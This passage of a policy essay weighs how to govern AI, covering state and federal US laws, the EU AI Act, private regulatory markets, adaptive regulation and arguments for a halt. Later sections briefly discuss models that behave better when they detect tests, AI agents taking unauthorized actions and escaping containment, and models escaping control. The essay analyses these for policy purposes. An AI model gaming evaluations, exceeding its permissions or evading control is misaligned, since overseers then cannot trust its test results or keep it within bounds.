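Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim traced more than 700 state policies over about seventy years. Until 2000, the best predictor of whether a state would adopt a policy was whether nearby states had adopted it, but since then it has been political alignment. In *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (2017), Butler, Volden and colleagues found in survey experiments that local officials were less willing to learn from places with the opposite ideology. The bias shrank when the description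 stressed that the policy had succeeded.

States often copy one another, but they learn from one another mainly when success is visible and politically acceptable. Health insurance had an obvious measure of success, but laws meant to prevent AI catastrophes do not, because a year without a catastrophe is normal with or without them.

### How several regulators fail

The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how a problem can go unaddressed when several regulators share responsibility for it. In 2014 an emergency manager appointed by the state switched the city's water supply to the Flint River. State regulators did not require the treatment that stops pipes from corroding, and lead entered the water. A federal scientist warned about the problem in 2015, but the Environmental Protection Agency did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. Local, state and federal government each had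 some responsibility for the water, and each could blame the others.

New York City's water system operates under the same federal structure and is an international model. In 1997 the city, the state, federal officials and upstate towns agreed on how to protect the land that the water comes from, and the city has avoided building a filtration plant for most of its supply. New York's written agreement on who would do what may explain the difference between the two cities, but the number of authorities does not.

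Critics add that the authorities rarely have equal power. In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance*, Morrison, Adger and colleagues distinguish the power to write rules from the power to interpret them in practice and the power to shape how people see the issue. European law requires governments to restore rivers, but local officials sympathetic to farmers have used their discretion to weaken its standards. Morrison and colleagues argue that having many institutions can hide this kind of manipulation. Similarly, a state could pass a strict AI law and then leave its enforcement to an office with no engineers.

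The Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding undesirable trajectories of collective action* gives a similar warning from within the tradition, describing systems that entrench inequality, private interests that use public authority for their own ends, and powerful groups that hide their intentions behind administrative burdens. Researchers know less about how common these failures are. Baldwin et al. (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, call for studies that trace how context and day-to-day operations lead to outcomes, and how those outcomes then change the system.

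Governments can also compete by weakening their rules. In 1978 the US Supreme Court let a national bank charge customers in any state the interest rates its home state allowed. South Dakota removed its cap, Citibank moved its credit card business there, and other states loosened their own limits. Car emissions rules became stricter instead, because a new car sold in California has to meet California's standards wherever it is made. Many other states then adopted those standards.

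Whether a company can avoid a state's rule by moving depends on whether the rule applies where the company is based or where its customers are. New York's frontier AI law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in the state, so a developer that moved its headquarters to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its New York customers.

### State AI laws

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. The New York law still gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office in the state's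 financial regulator to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) cites these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence of an emerging consensus. It proposes that Congress adopt what the states have developed, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Similar state laws lower compliance costs, but they also give the states less to compare. New York settled on California's approach before SB 53 had taken effect, so it could not have learned from the results.

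Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it but asked legislators to improve it. They postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining them. A mistake in Colorado's law would have affected only one state, and other states could watch before acting. But, as with the EU's high-risk rules, nobody learned whether the original duty would have reduced discrimination, because it never took effect.

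### One national rule or many state ones

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override state law by itself, so the main contest is in Congress, where the House draft that would preempt state laws for three years is one of several proposals.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating in September. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text and were still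 arguing over who would run the safety tests.

The best argument for one national rule is that catastrophic risks cross state borders. OpenAI points out that only the federal government has classified intelligence, expertise in nuclear and biological weapons, and secure computers on which to test models. A single agency would also find it harder to blame others. Companies would save money too. If each state law cost a developer an extra $1 million a year, 50 different laws would cost $50 million. That is 10 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold for large developers, but a very small share of OpenAI's revenue. It is also not obvious that voters in one state should set the terms on which everyone else gets a model.

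The best argument for state laws is that they are already in place, while Congress has yet to pass a frontier safety law. They also provide backup if federal oversight falls short, as it could under a proposal from OpenAI, which has an interest in a uniform and manageable rule. The proposal would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would not let it block them. If the center missed its deadline for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model anyway. With state frontier laws preempted, little other oversight would remain if the center were underfunded.

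The argument from learning is weaker for frontier models. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country and is likely to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, which leaves no comparison group. The argument is much stronger for local uses of AI, such as hiring software.

A federal minimum that states may exceed would keep most of the benefits of both federal and state rules, especially if every government used the same reporting form. The Clean Air Act similarly lets California apply for permission to set stricter car standards, which other states may then adopt. Developers would still face some differences between states. The arrangement also depends on federal restraint, and in 2025 Congress cancelled several of California's permissions.

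If Congress chooses full preemption, the Senate draft offers more in return than OpenAI's plan because it includes a power to stop a release, which New York gave up. Whether that is a good trade depends on the agency's staff and independence, which the reported terms do not specify.

### Europe's division of powers

The EU's AI Act assigns regulators by type of problem. The Commission's AI Office supervises the few developers of general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that other companies build on those models. This makes sense because a small country could hardly hire enough specialists to examine a frontier model but can inspect a local employer.

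A gap in oversight remains between national authorities and the EU's AI Office. If a German company builds a hiring tool on an American model and the tool discriminates, the company can blame the model, and the developer can blame how the company used it. The German authority may need the AI Office's help to get information about the model.

The European AI Board, with one representative from each member state, coordinates the national authorities. Decker's *Artificial intelligence governance in the European Union* treats the Board as a polycentric system within the EU's structure and argues that it could make regulation more responsive. This is a prediction based on a preliminary map of who deals with whom.

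The AI Board can only advise, whereas the European Data Protection Board can overrule a national regulator. Ireland leads most European privacy cases against American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In 2022 its regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Other national regulators objected, and in 2023 the European Data Protection Board issued a binding decision that led to a fine of €1.2 billion. The Commission can settle some disputes between national authorities over products, but the AI Board cannot force a lenient authority to act.

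### Private regulators

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren distinguished providing a public service from producing it. A city can decide how much mosquito control its residents should have and hire a company to do the spraying. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, applies a similar division to regulation. She proposed regulatory markets with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and they would work like this:

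1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, after they show that their methods achieve the outcome.
3. Each AI developer must choose one of them and follow its technical requirements.
4. The private regulators compete for developers as customers, and invest in better ways to test and monitor AI.
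5. The government checks the results and suspends or withdraws the license of any private regulator that falls short.

The closest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that makes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. But it has no competitors, and Hadfield thinks competition is essential because nobody yet knows the best way to make AI safe and someone has to pay to find out. Others propose a voluntary version where independent verification organizations certify developers. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill that did not pass, would have given certified companies some protection in lawsuits.

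Developers who can choose among private regulators may pick the least demanding one, a "race to the bottom" that Frazier, Hadfield and Freedman (2026) discuss in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Hadfield replies that a private regulator that fails the government's test loses its license and all its customers, and that its competitors have a reason to expose it. She also argues that customer fees would pay for more expertise than a public agency's budget does, and that regulatory capture would probably be no more likely than with a public regulator.

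The reply holds only if the government is likely enough to catch a lax regulator. Suppose a license is worth $50 million in future profit, and lenient tests would bring in an extra $5 million a year. Leniency pays if the yearly chance of losing the license is below 10 percent. The government must also be willing to withdraw the license. It may hesitate if only three firms can test frontier models, because closing one would leave a third of the market without a regulator.

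An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how verifiers are chosen and paid affects how honestly they report. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that pollution auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected routinely reported that plants met the limit when they did not. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Random assignment would remove the competition for customers that Hadfield wants, but regulators could keep the competition for licenses and add the rechecks.

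Regulatory markets look most promising where a government can measure the outcome, as it can with car accidents. They are harder to apply in one of Hadfield's examples, where the government would require that a model not raise the risk of a non-state group developing a bioweapon above the risk from existing tools. Nobody can observe that risk directly, so officials would have to judge the private regulators' methods instead, which takes much of the expertise they were relying on those regulators to provide. Private testers can still help, but a public body has to check their work and make the decision.

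### Whether to centralize international AI governance

The same choice arises internationally. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes and found two main arguments for a central body. It would have more political power than many small forums, and it would be more efficient, since governments would not have to send delegates to as many meetings. Poor countries would gain most from this efficiency, because they can least afford the diplomats.

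A central body can be slow and brittle. The appeals court of the World Trade Organization has not functioned since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. The EU, China and others then agreed on a substitute among themselves, which shows how other centers can provide backup. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership. The 1997 treaty banning landmines is strict, and the United States, Russia and China have never joined.

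Cihon, Maas and Kemp think other considerations depend on how the institutions are designed. Countries that can choose among forums may pick the one that suits them, as rich countries did when they moved intellectual property into trade talks in the 1980s. That can weaken rules, but it also lets governments get around a forum that is stuck. Separate institutions may also learn to coordinate on their own. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being, and advised watching whether the separate bodies organize themselves.

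AI safety needs both separate national rules and common ones. Countries can choose different rules for AI in schools, but protection against a dangerous model with published weights is only as strong as the rules in the laxest country, which favors common rules for that narrow set of models. The closest thing to self-organization is the network of government AI institutes, which nine countries and the EU founded in November 2024. Its members have tested the same models together to see whether their methods agree. OpenAI hopes the network could eventually help governments check whether others are keeping to agreed safeguards. The network has no power to make rules, and China, whose companies publish the strongest downloadable models, was not among its founders.

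## The case for adaptive AI regulation, premise by premise

Most proposals for adaptive AI rules rest on an analogy. Managers of ducks, fish and rivers could not predict how those systems would respond, but some of them did well by acting, watching the results and correcting course. Governments cannot predict AI either, so they should regulate it in the same way. The conclusion follows only if AI resembles those ecosystems in the respects that made the method work. There are six of these:

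1. The system changes slowly enough for regulators to learn between decisions.
2. Regulators can observe how it responds.
3. Society can survive the mistakes and correct them.
4. Someone has the authority and the money to change the rules.
5. The parties share enough goals to agree on what counts as success.
6. The people under the rules do not defeat the learning.

Most ecological programs failed because of problems with money, authority and conflicting interests. AI regulators will face the same problems, and with some kinds of AI they may also have too little time, poor data and no chance to correct a mistake.

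### Time to learn

The law professor Holly Doremus argues in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that agencies need adaptive management when they know little about a system, but knowing so little leaves them no strong reason to expect to learn fast enough to fix their mistakes. Scientists working on Chesapeake Bay, for instance, expected to need at least nine years to see how changes in farming affect the bay's water. That wait is tolerable because rivers and fertilizer will still work much the same way when the results arrive.

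AI models change much faster. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Fable 5.2 five months later. The pace is also increasing. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. It found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration (summarized in Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the researchers analyze the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

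| Process | Length | Model releases in that time, at one every five months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic | 11 weeks | 0.5 |
| EU review of prohibited and high-risk uses | 1 year | 2.4 |
| EU review of the AI Act's governance provisions | 4 years | 9.6 |
| Learning how farming affects Chesapeake Bay | At least 9 years | At least 21.6 |

Suppose a new model is released every five months, and half of what a regulator learns about one model still holds after the next release. If the regulator needs nine months to gather evidence and change a rule, 1.8 releases go by and about 29 percent of what it learned still holds (0.5^1.8). If it needs two years, about 4 percent still holds. If releases came twice as often, the nine-month figure would fall to 8 percent.

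However, regulators mostly need to learn about people and organizations, which change slowly. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that human and organizational change limits the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. If an education ministry finds that pupils learn more from AI tutors when teachers lead the sessions, the finding will probably hold for several model releases. A finding about which questions trick a model into describing a poison may not hold after the next update. Regulators therefore have time to learn about many uses of AI, but rarely about the properties of a particular model.

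AI could also make regulators faster, since models can read incident reports, run tests and draft analyses. But some steps would take as long as before. Suppose a rule change takes 18 months: six for the effects to appear, six for analysis and drafting, and six for consultation and objections. If AI made the analysis and drafting ten times faster, the total would fall to 12.6 months, a 30 percent reduction. To shorten the process much further, a legislature would have to cut back the consultation, which protects people from careless rules.

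The quality of AI's work is a second limit. When Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Judging whether a rule worked is similarly open-ended. A regulator using a model to supervise the company that built it would also have to make sure that the model does not favor that company.

### Seeing the response

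A duck survey works about as well at 5 million birds as at 10 million, but a test of AI models stops showing differences between them once they all score close to 100 percent, and regulators then need a new one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that bear on AI research are also getting harder to measure.

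Access is a further problem. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect secrets that could help its rivals. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on missing evidence.

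The redactions matter because one of the triggers in Anthropic's safety policy depends on how much AI has sped up progress. The policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, if AI plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic wrote in the papers for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra 2026) concludes from the published report that Anthropic seems to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted evidence, and outsiders cannot settle the question without that evidence.

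Governments could fix the access problem by law, giving an AI regulator the same power as bank examiners, who read confidential records without publishing them. The regulator would not need a company's permission to act on what it saw. Outside review can also expose weak arguments. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the company's conclusion that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. But METR warns that much of the redacted evidence in its later study could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so full access would not end every dispute.

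The main thing regulators lack for harm from everyday AI use is a common way to measure it. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardized and independently verified system to track this harm. Consistent measurement lets governments learn whether a rule works. For example, they could learn whether seat belt laws work only by counting road deaths the same way before and after the laws took effect.

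### Surviving the mistakes

Adaptive management cannot help with a single irreversible decision, as Doremus points out, but it can help when an agency makes many similar ones. A developer who fills in a wetland destroys it for good, but officials can use what they learn from the damage to decide what to require of the next applicant. AI companies also make many similar decisions, and regulators can learn from them as long as no single mistake is ruinous.

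LawAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks this year. Whether it is acceptable to learn from such failures depends on how often they could lead to catastrophe. Suppose regulators must see 20 failures to understand the cause. The chance of a catastrophe among them would be 0.2 percent if 1 failure in 10,000 led to one, and about 18 percent (1 − 0.99²⁰) if 1 in 100 did. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably rises as agents become more capable.

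Risk scholar Jonathan Wiener recommends adaptive regulation as the default, but he had already explained why it might not suit such cases. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener 2016) argues that the best reason for precaution against rare catastrophes is that people cannot learn from experience with them, rather than that they are uncertain. Wiener also expects politicians to neglect these risks, because people underrate dangers they have never seen and grow numb to very large numbers of victims, and because the threat of punishment afterward deters too little. So learning by doing can work under deep uncertainty, as it did for managing ducks, but the prospect of a mistake that nobody can recover from rules it out.

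### Authority and money

According to The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026), consensus on a rule is often so hard to reach that governments would rather keep the rule than reopen it, even when new evidence weighs against it. Scheduled reviews do not always help. American water pollution permits nominally last five years, but Doremus reports that in 2009 between 10 and 20 percent of them, depending on the region, were overdue for renewal. The agencies lacked the staff to review several hundred thousand permits on time.

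Many governments have not yet passed the AI rules that they would later need to revise. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) relays an interview with Scott Wiener (not the risk scholar), the California state senator behind SB 53, who won a seat in Congress in November. He had hoped that Congress would act decisively before the end of the year, but said that this did not appear to be happening. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, similarly finds that governments have mostly debated, drafted and waited while incidents multiplied.

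Legislatures can get around their own slowness by delegating power in advance, as the EU did when it let the Commission amend the compute threshold. That power is of little use without staff to exercise it, and radical optionality is in effect a plan to hire that staff early. Requiring an agency to review its rules is a weaker measure than giving it the power to act. *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), a paper on American rulemaking, proposes that agencies record the assumptions behind each rule and compare them with the outcome at scheduled points. But these reviews are not binding, and at Glen Canyon the agency had good evidence and still declined to act on it.

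### Agreeing on success

Williams and Brown want the people in an adaptive program to revisit its goals every few years. Doremus thinks this is a mistake, because what to protect and what to give up for it is a political question. Adaptive programs require long technical meetings, and only people with a large stake in the outcome and either expertise or the money to hire it attend. That objection is especially strong for AI, where the companies have the stake, the expertise and the money. A legislature should set the goals, and the adaptive program should work out how to reach them.

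The parties do not have to hold the same values. On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, Williams and Brown describe a board whose members wanted hydropower, native fish and boating, which compete for the same water. The board negotiated a starting plan with pulses of water that imitate the natural river, steady flows while fish spawn, and good boating in October. Each year, the board uses monitoring results to decide whether to adjust the plan. The members only had to agree on the starting plan and on how to measure its results.

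Such a bargain is quite possible for AI in schools or offices. It is much harder to reach between someone who thinks the next generation of models could kill everyone and someone who thinks millions of patients will die if those models are delayed. Each regards the other's policy as a disaster, and they could not learn from yearly measurements which of them is right until it was too late to matter.

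### Companies and models that defeat the learning

Fishing fleets have long undermined managers' plans by lobbying for higher quotas and sometimes by lying about their catch. Carlos Rafael, who owned one of the largest fleets in New England, pleaded guilty in 2017 to falsely reporting nearly 800,000 pounds of fish. He had reported cod and other tightly restricted species as haddock and other fish with generous quotas. Such false reports hide illegal catches and corrupt the data scientists use to estimate fish stocks.

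AI companies have more money than fishing fleets and supply more of the evidence. Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation and receives substantial funding from Anthropic, spent more than $3 million supporting Scott Wiener's campaign for Congress, according to Newsroom America. Opponents criticized the support, and Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first American lawmaker to pass AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Spending by both camps makes it less likely that one company will capture the regulator, but it also makes it harder to revise rules honestly, because every change counts as a win for one side's donors.

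Companies can also obey a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects them to split a high-risk system into parts, rename it, or shift a regulated function to customers or to another country. Compliance figures then improve while the harm moves to places regulators do not watch. Paz has no measurements of this, but companies clearly have an incentive to do it. Morgan (2018) sensibly suggests having "red teams" look for ways to game a rule before the government adopts it. Assigning auditors at random, which sharply reduced false reports in Gujarat, would help after adoption.

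Models that recognize tests create a problem that fisheries do not have. The nearest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and met the American limit for nitrogen oxides only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times that limit. Volkswagen's engineers designed the cars' software to do this, but a model could come to behave better during tests without anyone intending it, so an honest company could report misleading results. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. Regulators could likewise inspect random samples of what models do for real users, while protecting those users' privacy.

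### Three uses of AI

| Condition | Schools and hiring | AI agents in business software | Models with possible catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | Yes | Partly | Not about the models themselves |
| Visible response | In schools; in hiring only with audits | Yes, if vendors share their logs | Partly, and mostly with the developer's consent |
| Survivable mistakes | Yes, though some individuals suffer lasting harm | Mostly | Not the worst ones |
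| Authority and money | In schools; partly in hiring | Weak, because no regulator covers all uses | Partly in the EU, little in the US |
| Agreement on success | Mostly in schools; disputed in hiring | Mostly | No |
| Learning not defeated | Mostly in schools; not in hiring without checks | Partly | Not without independent tests |

Schools suit the method best, as the randomized trials of AI tutors showed. Xavier advises public bodies to rank each use of AI partly by how easily they could reverse an error. By that standard, a ministry could experiment freely with an AI tutor that explains fractions but should be much more careful with software that decides school admissions.

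Hiring looks similar but lacks good data, because applicants seldom know that software rejected them. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so the city could not tell an exempt employer from one that ignored the law. It would fix much of this to require a return from every large employer, even one that says "not covered", and to check some returns at random.

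People also disagree about how to define success in hiring. American regulators have traditionally treated a group's selection rate as a sign of discrimination if it is below 80 percent of the highest group's. If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio is 70 percent, which is below the threshold. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unequal outcomes of this kind. An adaptive program could measure how a rule changes the ratio, but that wouldn't settle the disagreement over whether the ratio matters.

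AI agents in business software are the most promising use that regulators have neglected. Parekh reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are examining tens of thousands of episodes in which agents did things nobody had asked for. These episodes are alarming, but they are common enough to study. Suppose an agent takes an unauthorized action in 1 percent of tasks, and a regulator wants to know whether requiring human approval for deletions and payments would halve that rate. At the usual statistical standards, a trial would need about 4,700 tasks in each group, which a large vendor could run in a day. Because tasks from the same customer resemble one another, the vendor should randomize by customer, which would require more tasks.

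Businesses can also reverse many of these errors if they keep backups, and they broadly agree with their customers that an agent should stick to its task. They mostly lack a regulator to order the trial and publish the result. The case for experimenting is weaker for agents that can attack outsiders' computers, because the people harmed never agreed to the test.

Development of the most dangerous models meets almost none of the conditions. The models change within months, developers control much of the evidence, the parties want opposite things, and the worst mistake could not be undone. Even tens of thousands of tests without a failure put only a loose upper limit on the chance of a rare one. Regulators can still learn about the smaller decisions that surround these models, such as how long an outside review should take, what a report must contain, and which security measures stop a test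 intruder. These decisions recur, and a wrong answer is usually survivable. But regulators should not experiment with releasing a model that might help someone kill millions of people.

### Adaptive rules by default

Jonathan Wiener's default fits this pattern well because he has a separate approach for extreme outcomes, where society could not survive a mistake. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* describes regulation as having both benefits and risks, because a rule that prevents one harm may cause another. Regulators therefore have to learn about their rules as well as about the technology. The default doesn't require Wiener to predict how AI will develop, only to assume that regulators have time to learn and can observe the effects.

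But someone has to decide which models belong in the exception before the evidence is available. Companies will argue for the default and campaigners for the exception. Scenario planning helps only with catastrophes that someone has imagined. One workable rule would be to put a model in the exception if independent evaluators cannot rule out a specified catastrophe, and take it out when they can. Wiener would add that caution has its own dangers, since slower progress in AI might leave the world less able to stop a pandemic.

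### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but unlike many who share that view, they do not conclude that institutions will be unable to keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. The new essay uses medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so patients will benefit sooner only if someone finds out which parts of a trial can safely go faster.

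Their position depends on society changing slowly enough to give governments time to learn, and on governments reforming themselves. They think governments can improve the chances of survival through resilience, the ability to absorb a failure and recover. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which makes resilience more practical than trying to control every model. A hospital that can run without its computers for a week is safer whichever company or country built the model that attacked it. They also criticize people who treat slower progress as the main defense because, in their view, those people share the industry's belief that superintelligence would overcome every other obstacle.

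The weak point is that attackers face fewer obstacles than defenders. A hospital needs a budget, legal approval and staff training before it can use a new security tool, but a criminal can download a model the same evening. If attacks spread as fast as software while defenses spread only as fast as organizations adopt them, slow adoption will make society more vulnerable. Kapoor and colleagues could fairly answer that this is why institutions need reform, but reform depends on authority and money that governments have been slow to provide. Resilience would also do little against a failure that disabled the institutions themselves.

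### The case for a halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, signed the statement.

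The argument's first premise is that a superintelligent system beyond human control would be a mistake nobody could correct. Tests cannot rule this out, because a model may behave differently once it is powerful enough to escape control. Companies will not stop development on their own while their rivals continue. Governments should therefore stop all of them and require them to prove their systems are safe, as drug companies must do before they sell a drug.

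Rapid progress strengthens the argument. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolates from METR's study that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, may be less than a year away. Mowshowitz thinks this would probably go badly and likely kill everyone, but stresses that governments could still stop the laboratories. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, a yearly review might happen only once before the outcome was settled. The best reply comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who see a growing gap between AI performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. METR's evidence mostly concerns easily checked tasks.

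A halt needs more authority than adaptive regulation does, because the United States and China would both have to enforce it. Supporters point out that the largest training runs use tens of thousands of specialized chips from a few manufacturers, so governments could find them. That is true today, but better algorithms will make smaller and less visible runs more dangerous. It is also unclear what evidence would justify ending the halt if researchers could not study the systems in question.

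The most defensible pause would cover only systems able to do most AI research without people, let work on weaker models continue, and specify the tests that would lift it. Amodei's proposal to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one is a more limited version of the same idea. Anyone who accepts that one mistake could be irreversible has good reason to want more than that, and the remaining dispute is mostly over whether governments could enforce it.

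### The case against early regulation

Opponents of early rules think governments will learn more by waiting. *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (prof serious, 2026), a chartered engineer's blog post, argues that rules based on speculative harms can write early assumptions into law, protect established companies and block the experiments that would show where the risks lie. An interview published by AEI, a free-market think tank, includes a similar complaint that early proposals rested on "guesstimates" about a technology the public had only just begun to use. The best evidence for this view is past laws that soon became outdated, such as the American home taping law of 1992.

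prof serious accepts engineering codes and legal penalties where a failure has a credible technical basis, and wants governments to invest in detecting harm and responding quickly and in proportion. The argument therefore assumes that society can survive the mistakes and that officials have the means to act fast. For AI tutors, office software and many other uses, the first assumption is reasonable, and a heavy rule written today could easily do more harm than good.

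The second assumption is doubtful, because a government cannot respond quickly to incidents if companies do not have to report them or if it lacks the powers to act. Opponents who rely on this assumption should therefore support reporting duties, trained inspectors and emergency powers now. This year's containment failures also meet prof serious's standard of a credible technical basis, so rules on securing AI agents are hard to dismiss as speculative.

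Xavier notes that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma," in which early action can entrench weak measures and waiting can leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting is more dangerous for some harms than for others. If a hiring tool is bad, the evidence is a few hundred unfair rejections, for which a court can order compensation. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the clearest evidence would be an attack. Opponents of early rules who want to wait even in that case need to name weaker evidence that would be enough to justify acting, such as a failed safeguard or a government test result.
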